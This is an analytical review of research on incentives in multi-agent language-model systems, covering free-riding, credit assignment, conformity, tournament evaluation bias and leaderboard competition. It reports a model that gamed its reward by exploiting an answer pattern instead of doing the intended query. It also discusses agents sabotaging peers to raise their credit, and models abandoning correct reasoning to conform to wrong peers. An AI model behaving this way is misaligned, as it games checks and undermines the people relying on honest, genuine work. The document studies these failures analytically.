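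Suppose agents A and B share a reward for the team's success, and they succeed independently with probabilities p and q. If the task requires only one of them to succeed, the team's chance is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The cross derivative is −1, which means that increasing p reduces the gain from increasing q, so their efforts are substitutes. If the task requires both to succeed, the team's chance is pq and the cross derivative is +1, so their efforts are complements.

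Dividing one reward of 100 does more damage in the second task. Even if B works, A gains only 16 points from working and loses 20 to the effort, so both slack. Together they end up with 16 points instead of the 24 they would get by both working.

### Do language models pay to help a partner?

Malenfant tested language models in a two-agent game where the weaker result limits the joint outcome. Each agent must choose from a set of options in its own case, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, but it takes a penalty for the query and gives up a separate question worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing the best safe option in its own case, and each earns another 0.50 if both do.

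With a query penalty of 0.10, each agent gets a reward of 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. Querying is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is at least 90% likely to query too.

To isolate an agent's own incentive, Malenfant scripted a partner that always queried, and varied the query cost, k, and the tested agent's share of the team reward. The team reward is worth 1 in total, so querying gains the agent its share and costs it 0.35 + k. A selfish agent should query only if its share is above 0.35 + k, or 45% when k is 0.10. Three models changed their behaviour close to this boundary:

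| Model | Average distance from the boundary | Queries if querying loses 0.05 | Queries if it makes no difference | Queries if it gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The small average distance is misleading for Opus. It queried in 46% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, so it must have queried more often when it had more to lose than when it had only 0.05 to lose. Fable 5 queried in 98% of these decisions. Both models had answered every test question about the payoffs correctly, and in their stated reasons they sometimes acknowledged the loss but put their partner's safety first. Muse Spark 1.1 queried more often when its share was larger, but its query rate never fell below 50%.

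Some models therefore decline to take a costly action when their share of the reward is too small. This result doesn't show how they respond to a partner's effort, because the scripted partner always made the same choice.

In the full game, where the partner was also a language model, Sol cooperated more than a selfish agent would. Once a query costs more than 0.15, an agent earns more by answering its own question, even if its partner is certain to query. Sol still queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30 and didn't almost completely stop until the cost reached 0.40. Fable, by contrast, queried only 6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. It may have doubted that its partner would query, which is a good reason not to query in this kind of task, but the experiment didn't measure its expectations.

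A team can also fail without anyone slacking. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, queried 78% of the time but passed on the information in only 9% of cases. Teams can succeed without doing the intended work, too. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts in response to scores, to increase the team's reward. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100% while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts told the agents to choose the second most valuable. Removing that pattern cut the success rate to 12.5%, and reversing it cut the rate to zero. Skipping the query wasn't free-riding, because the partner lost nothing while the pattern held.

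### Lazy agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents became lazy during training in ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns working on a mathematical problem. Both agents use the same model parameters with different prompts, and receive the same reward for the final answer. As training went on, the reasoning agent often returned blank replies or repeated the plan.

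Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its steps from the model and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. A prompt discouraging trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6%.

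Neither agent gained by slacking, since effort carried no penalty and they shared one set of parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to the training objective, a version of GRPO for conversations that divides each conversation's contribution to the update by its number of turns, to keep long conversations from dominating. If two conversations get the same reward, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter one counts twice as much. A short success therefore gets stronger reinforcement, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training.

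This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues argue that training also penalises short failures less, but dividing by a smaller number makes penalties larger as well as rewards. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the rewards and penalties for each cancel out on average, because GRPO measures them relative to the group's mean. The division should then favour neither length.

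The remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and makes two other changes. It gives extra credit to steps that influence what follows, averaging the influence of similar steps across several attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

| Base model | One agent trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
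|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

These figures are average accuracies on seven mathematical benchmarks. Two agents with a shared reward did worse than one agent alone until Zhang and colleagues changed the training. All three changes seem to matter, because the 7B version of Dr. MAMR scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench with all three, but 47.9% with the division restored, 45.3% without credit for influence and 50.6% without restarts.

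Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading step can change what follows as much as a helpful one.

### Credit for the difference an agent makes

Counterfactual credit compares the team's result with the result it would have had without the agent being credited. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The paper's method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker. The Thinker's credit is positive if only the joint answer is correct, negative if only the Solver's own answer is correct, and zero if both are correct. A shared reward would credit the Thinker when both are correct, even if its reasoning made no difference.

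Li and colleagues say that subtracting the Solver's result without the Thinker from the shared reward discourages free-riding, but their own proof limits the claim. That result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it can change the noise in the Thinker's updates but not the expected update. The Thinker therefore has the same incentive as under the full shared reward.

It is doubtful that CCPO even reduces noise when it runs on GRPO. The proof compares counterfactual credit with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the mean reward for the same prompt, which removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty. The Solver's luck in its separate attempt is unrelated to the joint attempt, so subtracting the separate result adds noise, just as subtracting one agent's score from another's does when the two scores have no noise in common.

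The results are mixed. With GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. On four other benchmarks, CCPO scored higher in nine comparisons and lower in five. On AMC23, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35% with CCPO and 25% with a shared reward, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 45% with CCPO and 57.5% with a shared reward. With GSPO, OLMo3-7B scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared reward. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

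The trained Thinkers did contribute something, since removing them at test time lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three teams tested. Their contribution can't be attributed to CCPO, because the same test wasn't run on teams trained with a shared reward.

#### When contributions overlap

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing credit by Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the team over every order in which the agents could join. With two agents, A's credit is the average of what it would achieve alone and what it adds when B is already on the team. The paper argues that this prevents free-riding, gives almost no credit for duplicated work and leaves agents nothing to gain from sabotage. It has no experiments, but these claims can be tested on the earlier example.

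Take the task where one success is enough, with a reward of 100 and both agents working. Before subtracting the cost of effort, A's position is as follows:

| Method | A's reward | Part of it due to A's effort | A's reward if B slacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team reward to each agent | 96 | 8 | 88 |
| Result minus the result without A | 16 | 8 | 48 |
| Shapley value | 48 | 24 | 64 |

With counterfactual credit, A's gain from working stays at 8, less than the 20 it gives up by working, so A still does better to leave the work to B. Shapley credit raises that gain to 24, so both agents work. This stops the free-riding, but it does so by rewarding duplicated effort, since the second agent adds little.

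Both methods also introduce rivalry. If B slacks, the team's chance of success falls from 96% to 88%, but A's credit rises by 32 points under counterfactual credit and by 16 under Shapley. Under a full team reward, A's reward would have fallen by 8 points.

An agent can increase its credit by sabotaging another if the damage remains in the run used to measure what happens without it. Suppose success is worth 100 and either of two agents, A and B, is certain to succeed alone. Each gets 50 under Shapley credit and nothing under counterfactual credit. If A disables B and then succeeds, A gets 100 under either method, as long as B stays disabled in the run without A. If the system restores B for that run, A gains nothing from the sabotage. Yang and colleagues' method regenerates the remaining agents' messages after removing an agent, which would undo the effect of a misleading message but not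 necessarily restore a deleted file.

If both agents must succeed, neither gains when the other slacks. But Shapley credit brings back Holmström's problem because its shares must add up to the whole reward. A receives half of any success, so working gains it only 16 points when B works, and both agents slack. Counterfactual credit gives each agent the full 32 points because its credits need not add up to the reward.

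Malenfant also used counterfactual comparisons to optimise prompts. The method, CREDIT, replays each game with and without the query and varies which option is unsafe while keeping the visible information the same. Muse then queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game, so it no longer relied on the pattern. But when the pattern was reversed, querying improved on the best result without it only 7% of the time, so Muse had learned to query even where it was usually unnecessary.

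### Losses that aren't slacking

Groups can also do worse than expected because their members make the same mistakes or copy each other. Each cause should show up differently in the evidence. Slacking should depend on an agent's costs and its share of the reward, as querying did for Sol. Mistakes that come from a shared model should appear even when the agents work apart, while copying should disappear if they can't see each other's answers.

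Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent agents a group is worth. The title refers to Max Ringelmann's classic finding that people contribute less as their team grows. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, N agents provide as much independent evidence as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents can be worth more than two.

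When 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated difficult arithmetic word problems, their answers were about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When each agent saw only its own earlier answer, or irrelevant text instead of its peers' answers, the figure was about six. The larger loss, from 30 to about six, therefore occurred even when agents could not see their peers' answers. Seeing those answers removed about 70% of the variety that remained. On difficult multiple-choice questions, agreement was already about 0.97 before the agents communicated, so conformity can explain little of the loss there.

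Agents that all find the right answer have no variety, so less variety isn't always a loss. But on the word problems, whether one agent was right remained strongly correlated with whether the others were, in every condition. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing different models raised the limit, while changing how the agents communicated did not. The agents were not penalized for effort and had no private rewards, so there is no reason to attribute the losses to free-riding.

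The bystander effect is people's tendency to help less when others are present. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, by Shehata and Li (2026), describes similar behaviour in models as "cognitive loafing". Its experiments gave models simulated peers who endorsed a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and from 100% to 23% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

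Much of this looks like conformity. In one condition with two peers, 68% of the models' internal reasoning was valid but only 23% of their final answers were correct. A model that works out the right answer and then gives the wrong one has saved no effort. Shehata and Li also found cases where models disengaged from the task, which could be slacking. An experiment could test for slacking by telling a model that capable peers are working on the same task, hiding their answers, and checking whether the model uses fewer tokens.

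## Do head-to-head results measure what each agent can do?

Evaluators run contests between agents to predict how the agents will perform elsewhere, so what a score should estimate depends on where the agents will be used. A company that wants an agent to repair software needs to know how good the repairs will be on tasks like its own, at a budget it can afford. The agent's rivals in the evaluation won't be there, so ideally they wouldn't affect the estimate. If the company instead wants an agent to bid in auctions, it needs to know the agent's expected payoff against the bidders in those auctions.

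In many tournaments, an agent's score is its average win rate,

Sᵢ = average of Pᵢⱼ(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all opponents j,

where Pᵢⱼ is agent i's chance of beating agent j, and eᵢ and eⱼ are their efforts. This average can change while agent i's ability stays the same. Either agent may adjust its effort to its opponent, the agents may help or harm each other's work, and the evaluator decides which opponents to include.

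Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. If all three always make the same effort and their results fit the Bradley-Terry method exactly, A beats C 69% of the time and leads B by 70 rating points. Now suppose C gives up when it meets A, as an agent that is behind may when effort has a downside, and A wins 90% of their games. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings put A 131 points ahead of B, almost double the earlier lead, even though A and B play each other exactly as before.

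Interference between agents has a similar effect. If A and B are equally good but A slows down B's server, A might win 70% of their games instead of 50%. Those extra wins don't make A more useful to a customer who later uses it alone.

### The choice of opponents

The average can mislead even if every agent makes a constant effort and leaves the others alone. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. All three then average 50%. If two exact copies of C join the tournament and tie with C and each other, the averages change:

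| Agent | Average with three agents | Average after two copies of C join |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

A now faces three opponents it usually loses to, and B faces three it usually beats. Ratings don't solve the problem. Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to the larger tournament put B 174 points above A, which implies that B beats A 73% of the time, but A still beats B 80% of the time.

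Such reversals happen only when a single scale of strength can't describe the results. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, adding copies would change average win rates but not the expected rating differences. Evaluators can check how well the model fits by comparing each pair's observed win rate with the one their ratings imply. They can also publish the results for every pair, or count identical agents as one opponent, which would return A, B and C to 50%. Counting is harder when developers enter near-copies, because someone must decide how similar two agents have to be to count as one.

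A fixed panel of opponents prevents new entrants from changing old scores. The scores still depend on which opponents are on the panel, so the panel should resemble the opponents the agent will face in use.

### CodeClash

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models wrote programs that competed in six games, including poker, tank combat and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer memory. Each tournament had 15 rounds. In each round, an agent had up to 30 turns and $1 to edit its program, without access to its opponent's code. The two programs then played each other, and both agents received the logs. Agents could remember earlier rounds only through files they had left for themselves. Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680.

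Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an Elo rating of 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. When Yang and colleagues resampled the tournaments, about 98% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Resampling tests whether luck decided the ranking, but the choice of games also affected it. Claude's rating was 1641 in Core War and 1248 in poker, while GPT-5's was 1199 in Core War and 1599 in poker. On a simple average of the ratings in each game, Claude leads GPT-5 by 32 points, but without Core War, Claude would trail by 50.

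The ratings also reflect how much effort each model put in. Claude usually took 23 of its 30 turns, while GPT-5 and o3 typically stopped after about 15. No agent reached the cost limit. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between such habits and win rates, but a comparison of different models can't show how well o3 would have done if it had used 23 turns.

Each model's average number of turns stayed fairly steady from round to round, so there is no sign that effort changed as a tournament developed. But this average combines tournaments the model was winning with ones it was losing, and the model could have worked harder in some and less in others without changing it. Separating the existing logs by who was ahead would help to show whether this happened.

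Models rarely recovered from a defeat. Claude won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those after a loss, and o3's win rate fell from 65% to 26%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as an inability to reconsider a failing strategy. However, a model that never changed could produce the same pattern, because it loses more often against opponents and in games that don't suit it. Suppose Claude wins 95% of rounds in two-thirds of its tournaments and 23% in the rest, regardless of the previous result. It would then win 71% of rounds overall and 31% of those after a loss.

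In a separate test in one game, three of the models could read their opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5's win rate rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6%, while Claude's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 opened its opponent's code in only 13% of rounds, compared with 99% for Claude and 53% for Gemini. GPT-5 may have made good use of the few times it looked, or the other two may have written worse programs because they spent turns reading. We can't tell which from win rates, because one model's gain is always another's loss.

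CodeClash also includes a more absolute test, in which a model climbs a ladder of programs written by people. The ladder has 58 programs in one game and 264 in Core War. The programs never change, so a model's progress doesn't depend on how hard an opponent works or which other models take part. None of the models tested reached the top of either ladder.

Neither test measures everything a customer might want from a programmer. Claude created more than 30 files per tournament and never used about 18 of them again. This clutter could make the code harder to maintain, but it carries no penalty in a contest decided only by how the finished program performs.

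### CATArena

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CATArena*, had agents write programs to play Texas hold'em, chess, bridge and gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. The agents revised their programs over four rounds, receiving the match logs, the leaderboard and the other agents' code after each round. The evaluation compared every program with all the others, including those from earlier and later rounds, and measured an agent's progress by how steeply its average result rose.

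Pooling programs from different rounds shows progress that scoring each round separately would miss. Suppose two agents improve equally, so that their second programs always beat both first programs, and programs from the same round tie. Scored separately, each agent gets 50% in both rounds, as though neither had improved. If each program plays the other three, the first programs score 17% and the second programs 83%.

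These averages still depend on the pool, and the agents change the pool when they copy each other. In Texas hold'em, Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own methods and copied a rival's. If several agents copy a program that beats A's, A's average falls, just as it did when copies of C joined the tournament.

Fu and colleagues report that the agents' scores converged in three of the four games, and attribute this to copying. The evidence for convergence is weak. In gomoku, the correlation between the round number and the spread of scores was only −0.05. In bridge it was −0.82, but with four rounds, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance almost one time in five.

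CATArena also has two tasks with absolute scores, so it can show whether rivals' work changes the quality of an agent's own. One of them, OIBench, asks for fast solutions to programming problems. Fu and colleagues compared second-round programs that agents wrote with and without their peers' code:

| Agent | First round | Second round, own feedback only | Second round, with peers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
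| Claude | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Gemini | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Doubao | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Claude and Qwen did much better with their peers' code, while Doubao and DeepSeek failed completely. If these differences are real, one agent's work changed another's absolute result, which is an effort spillover that doesn't depend on relative scoring. Some of the differences may be luck, however, because each round had only five problems and agents sometimes produced code that didn't run.

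Repeated runs also varied more than Fu and colleagues suggest. They repeated the first two rounds four times and describe the rankings as highly consistent. But in the first round of gomoku, the ranks of four of the six agents in the main group had standard deviations of about 1.5 to 1.9. Random ranks would have a standard deviation of about 1.7.

### ZeroSumEval

In their main experiments with ZeroSumEval, Alyahya and colleagues had 13 models play seven games in more than 7,000 simulations. In some of these games, a model can win because its opponent fails. In MathQuiz, a "teacher" receives a number and writes a math problem whose answer is that number. The teacher must then solve the problem without seeing the number. The "student" wins by solving the problem, or automatically if the teacher fails. Students answered incorrectly in fewer than 10% of games, so most models won most of their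 games as students. Those wins are weak evidence of mathematical skill.

PyJail has a similar design. One model builds a restricted programming environment and must show that it can break out before its opponent tries. Models broke out of their own environments less than 2% of the time, so the opponent's skill at breaking out seldom mattered.

A combined rating can also hide very different abilities. In Gandalf, one model guards a password while another tries to talk the guard into revealing it. Most models could guard the password, but only a few extracted one. o3-mini-high was among those few, yet it had the lowest overall rating of the 13 models, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first. The overall ranking would mislead a customer looking for a model to test another system's defences.

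Alyahya and colleagues could identify these patterns because they recorded how each game ended as well as who won. They also varied effort by prompting some models to reason step by step before each move. This raised some models' chess ratings, lowered others', and made no significant difference in MathQuiz. More reasoning didn't reliably improve a model's standing, partly because the reasoning was sometimes wrong.

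### Why ranked tournaments reward spite

Some tournaments are meant to find agents that cooperate well. The best-known are two that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They made famous a strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that ranking the entrants undermines the purpose of such tournaments.

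Ranking creates the same incentive for spite as selection on relative success. Suppose A has 300 points, B has 310, and A can give up one point to lower B's score by 100 without being caught. If the organiser rewards the higher rank, A gains by doing so because it then leads 299 to 210. The organiser credits A with a good strategy, although A has made the pair 101 points worse off.

The most principled alternative is to pay entrants in proportion to their points. Oesterheld considers this impractical because it would pay people simply for entering, and an entry fee could bring the tournament under gambling laws. Organisers also can't control prestige, which tends to go to whoever finishes first.

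His remedy is to divide the entrants at random into two groups. Everyone in one group plays everyone in the other, and the organiser ranks each entrant only within its own group. An entrant never competes for rank with an opponent it plays, so it gains nothing by lowering that opponent's points. In the example above, A would lose a point and its rank could only get worse. Conferences can apply the same principle by not assigning reviewers to papers that compete with their own.

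#### What the split costs

Splitting the entrants into two groups gives less information about each one. With 40 entrants, each would normally face 39 opponents. Oesterheld says the split reduces this to 19, but an entrant in a group of 20 would face all 20 members of the other group. If opponents are a random sample, the standard error of an entrant's average rises by about 40%.

The split can also make pool dependence worse. Suppose an entrant plays like A in the earlier example, and the other group has 12 members that play like C and eight that play like B. The entrant would average 44%, or 56% if those numbers were swapped. Everyone in its group faces the same opponents, but those opponents suit some strategies better than others. An organiser could reduce the error by repeating the tournament with new random groups. However, combining the results into one ranking would bring back the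 incentive for spite, because entrants would again compete for rank with opponents they had played.

Entrants would also regain a reason to harm their opponents if they expected outsiders to merge the two groups' rankings. If the organiser publishes the strategies, anyone can run a full tournament and publish a single ranking. If the organiser publishes only the scores, people can still treat the higher-scoring of the two winners as the real champion. That comparison is fairly reliable when there are many entrants, because both groups face a similar range of opponents.

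An organiser who publishes only how far each entrant finished behind its group's winner may not prevent this. Suppose each group includes an entrant that always defects, and it finishes 40 points behind the winner in the first group and 60 behind in the second. If the two defectors scored about the same, the second group's winner scored about 20 points more than the first's.

Publishing only the ranks would hide this, but then readers couldn't tell whether the runner-up lost by one point or a hundred. Oesterheld adds that a close second place would bring less recognition, which could encourage entrants to take more risk.

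Whether the remedy is worth these drawbacks depends on the game and the field of entrants. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because players have few ways to hurt each other at little loss to themselves, but expects complex games to offer more. The incentive for spite, like that for sabotage, is also weaker in a large field, unless only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other.

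### Best alone but not in competition

Removing rivals from an evaluation doesn't always make it more accurate. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies markets in which people use AI tools to produce content and earn less when others produce the same thing. Its model is based on the word game Scattergories, in which players receive a letter and a category, such as "S" and "fish", and score only if their answer is valid and nobody else gives it. "Salmon" is a good answer for someone playing alone but a poor one if everybody thinks of it.

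Suppose tool X knows only two valid answers and always gives one of them, each equally often. Tool Y knows ten, including those two, and gives each 8% of the time. The other 20% of its answers are invalid. If everyone uses the same tool, a player's chance of scoring is:

| Number of players | Everyone uses X | Everyone uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 6% | 57% |

X is better on a benchmark that tests one answer at a time, but Y is much better in a crowded market. The best choice also depends on what the other players use. Against four players who use Y, a player scores 72% of the time with X and 57% with Y. If the four use X instead, the player scores 6% of the time with X and 65% with Y.

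Raghavan proves a more general version. In the model, players can make a tool's answers more or less varied, but can't change which answers the tool assigns a higher probability. Stronger competition leads players to choose more variety, though still less than would be best for the group. Some tools do better when competition is weak and others when it is strong, so a single measure of quality can't rank them for every market.

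Raghavan then had language models play Scattergories and found strong evidence that the best model depended on the level of competition. The results also suggested that models with worse answers would keep some of the market, as X does when most players use Y. Real models only roughly satisfy the assumption that prompting can't change a tool's order of preference, but the experiments didn't rely on it. Changing the prompt also varied a model's answers much less than switching models did.

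For a company in such a market, a contest can be a better guide than a solo benchmark, as long as the contest rivals use the same tools as the company's real competitors. The result doesn't apply to a company that just wants a bug fixed, since a correct fix is equally useful if ten other agents find it. It could reverse where similarity is valuable, as when products have to work together.

### A test for effort spillover

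Evaluators can find out whether an agent's effort depends on its rivals by giving it the same tasks, the same budget and no memory of earlier runs under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent is told |
|---|---|
| Alone | A fixed standard will determine its score |
| Ranked | Its score will depend on its rank among unnamed agents |
| Weak rival | Its score will depend on beating an agent with poor past results |
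| Strong rival | Its score will depend on beating an agent with excellent past results |

The rivals' work should be stored in advance, so that the agent can't harm it and the rivals can't react. The agent should see the rivals' past scores but not their answers, because the OIBench results suggest that reading a peer's work can change an agent's own work for reasons other than competition. The evaluator records tokens and tool calls, and a grader marks each result on an absolute scale without knowing which condition it came from.

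Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of being ranked, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the rival's strength. Suppose an agent uses 20,000 tokens and solves 60% of tasks both alone and against a strong rival, but uses 12,000 tokens and solves 52% against a weak one. It saves effort when it expects to win, so its success rate against weak rivals understates what it can do. If its success rate falls while its token use stays the same, reduced effort is a less likely cause than something else, such as a riskier method. If neither changes, any difference in its win rate comes from the opponents.

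Changes in effort are easier to detect than changes in quality. If token use averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, about 400 runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 65% with the same probability takes about 1,500 runs per condition. Running the same tasks in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

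The evaluator should repeat the test with and without a penalty for token use, because a result without the penalty may not apply to a benchmark that has one. In a further condition, the evaluator could replace the stored strong rival with an equally strong live one that shares the agent's files or server. Any extra change in quality would come from the agents' effects on each other's work.

CodeClash has most of what such a test needs. It records how many turns each model takes, and its human-written programs could serve as the weak and strong rivals. To measure absolute quality, the evaluator could play each finished program against a separate, fixed set of opponents that the agent had never faced.

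## How do leaderboards change what developers build?

A leaderboard influences what developers train a model on, long before anyone ranks the model, by making some improvements more valuable than others. A developer can respond by investing in a skill, but it can also enter extra copies of a model or train on the test questions. Outsiders seldom see how developers divide their budgets, so most of the evidence comes from theory, simulations and changes in published scores.

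### Competing on several skills

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that divide their investment among skills such as coding, maths and writing. A production function, which can differ between developers, turns investment into capability. If developer i has capability θᵢₖ in skill k, it beats developer j on that skill with probability σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ), where σ can be the logistic curve behind Elo ratings. Against a single rival, its payoff is

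Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − the cost of its total investment,

where wₖ is the weight the evaluation gives to skill k. With several rivals, the first term is an average over them. Each skill works like one of Lazear and Rosen's tournaments, so a rival's improvement encourages whoever leads in that skill and discourages whoever trails.

If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same mix of skills. Raman and colleagues use a two-developer example to show how comparative advantage can lead developers to build different skills instead. Two skills count equally, and each developer is strong in a different one. Investing x raises capability by log(1 + x) in a developer's strong skill but by only ¼ log(1 + x) in its weak one, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing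 in the other. A little more investment in the strong skill would return 1/18 per unit, which equals its cost, while investment in the weak skill would return only 1/36.

Varying the figure of ¼ shows how large the advantage has to be. Similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle between the two developers' capabilities. It is 1 if they have the same skills in the same proportions and 0 if they share no skills.

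| Productivity in the weak skill (strong skill = 1) | Investment in the strong skill | Investment in the weak skill | Win rate in the strong skill | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 60% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% | 1 |

In every row, each developer wins half of all comparisons. Each would win the same share if neither invested, so both would be better off that way.

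The evaluator's weights also affect how much developers invest. If the evaluator in the original example raises the weight on the first skill from 50% to 70%, the developer that is strong in that skill increases its investment from 1 to 1.55, and the other developer cuts its investment from 1 to 0.32. At 80%, the other developer stops investing, because the skill it is good at counts too little to be worth the investment and it is too inefficient at the first skill.

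Developers with very different methods can still build similar models. In another of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers can choose between two kinds of investment, and the kind that works well for one works badly for the other. Each developer puts all its money into a different kind, yet their models' capabilities end up in almost identical proportions because both developers are trying to improve the more heavily weighted skill.

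### What the ratings show

Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with ratings from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing. For each developer's best model, they removed the effects of its overall strength and each category's general difficulty from the ratings, which left the model's relative strengths and weaknesses.

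The similarity between pairs of developers averaged −0.048, compared with −0.051 when the researchers randomly shuffled the scores. This is weak evidence against convergence, because subtracting each category's average removes any profile that all developers share. If the developers were identical, only noise would remain, and it would look much like the shuffled data.

Differences that last are better evidence. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was on the same side of its expected score in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better than expected at creative writing. The quarters aren't independent, because a model can stay on top for several of them, but if the side were random each quarter, it would very rarely stay the same for so long. The differences grew at first and then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialised, though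 they still differ.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability score and used it to predict results on 38 benchmarks. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

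Overall performance has converged more clearly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between Arena's leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Some of this would happen even if developers weren't catching up, because the fiftieth-best model is usually closer to the top when more models are ranked.

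Raman and colleagues also studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many developers' models. To measure how widely usage was spread, they took the inverse of the sum of squared market shares. This number is 2 if two developers have half the market each and about 1.5 if they have 80% and 20%. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it rose 2.7-fold for developers and 2.4-fold for models. That fits a market in which several good models serve different needs, but prices, new entrants and automatic routing could also have spread the traffic. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these trends.

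### Do developers respond to rivals?

Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues examined 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For every ten points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by an extra 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2.

This pattern is only weak evidence that developers respond to competition, because the calculation adjusts separately for every category in every quarter. Most developers face the same leader in a category at any given time, so the adjustment removes most of the variation in the leader's score and leaves mainly differences in the developers' own earlier scores.

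A second regression separates the effect of a rival's strength from that of a developer's own weaknesses. If developers closed 48% of any gap with a rival, a rival that was ten points stronger would make the new model 4.8 points stronger. The estimate was instead −0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.1 to 1.5. Raman and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects a developer's own weaknesses more than its rivals' strength. They add that diminishing returns could explain it, since the first improvements in a neglected skill are often the easiest.

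In the model, rivalry also gives developers no reason to favour their weak skills, because an extra point raises the chance of winning as much for a developer 50 points behind as for one 50 points ahead. A developer will concentrate on a skill where it is behind only if that skill is easier to improve or carries more weight.

Some of the apparent catch-up may be due to chance. The regression compares each model with its developer's own average in that category, and an unusually weak model is likely to come before a more typical one. Even if scores drifted at random from release to release, a data set with about nine releases per developer would produce a coefficient of roughly 0.3. Raman and colleagues estimated that noise in the votes could contribute 0.10 to 0.14, but their estimate doesn't cover random variation in the models themselves.

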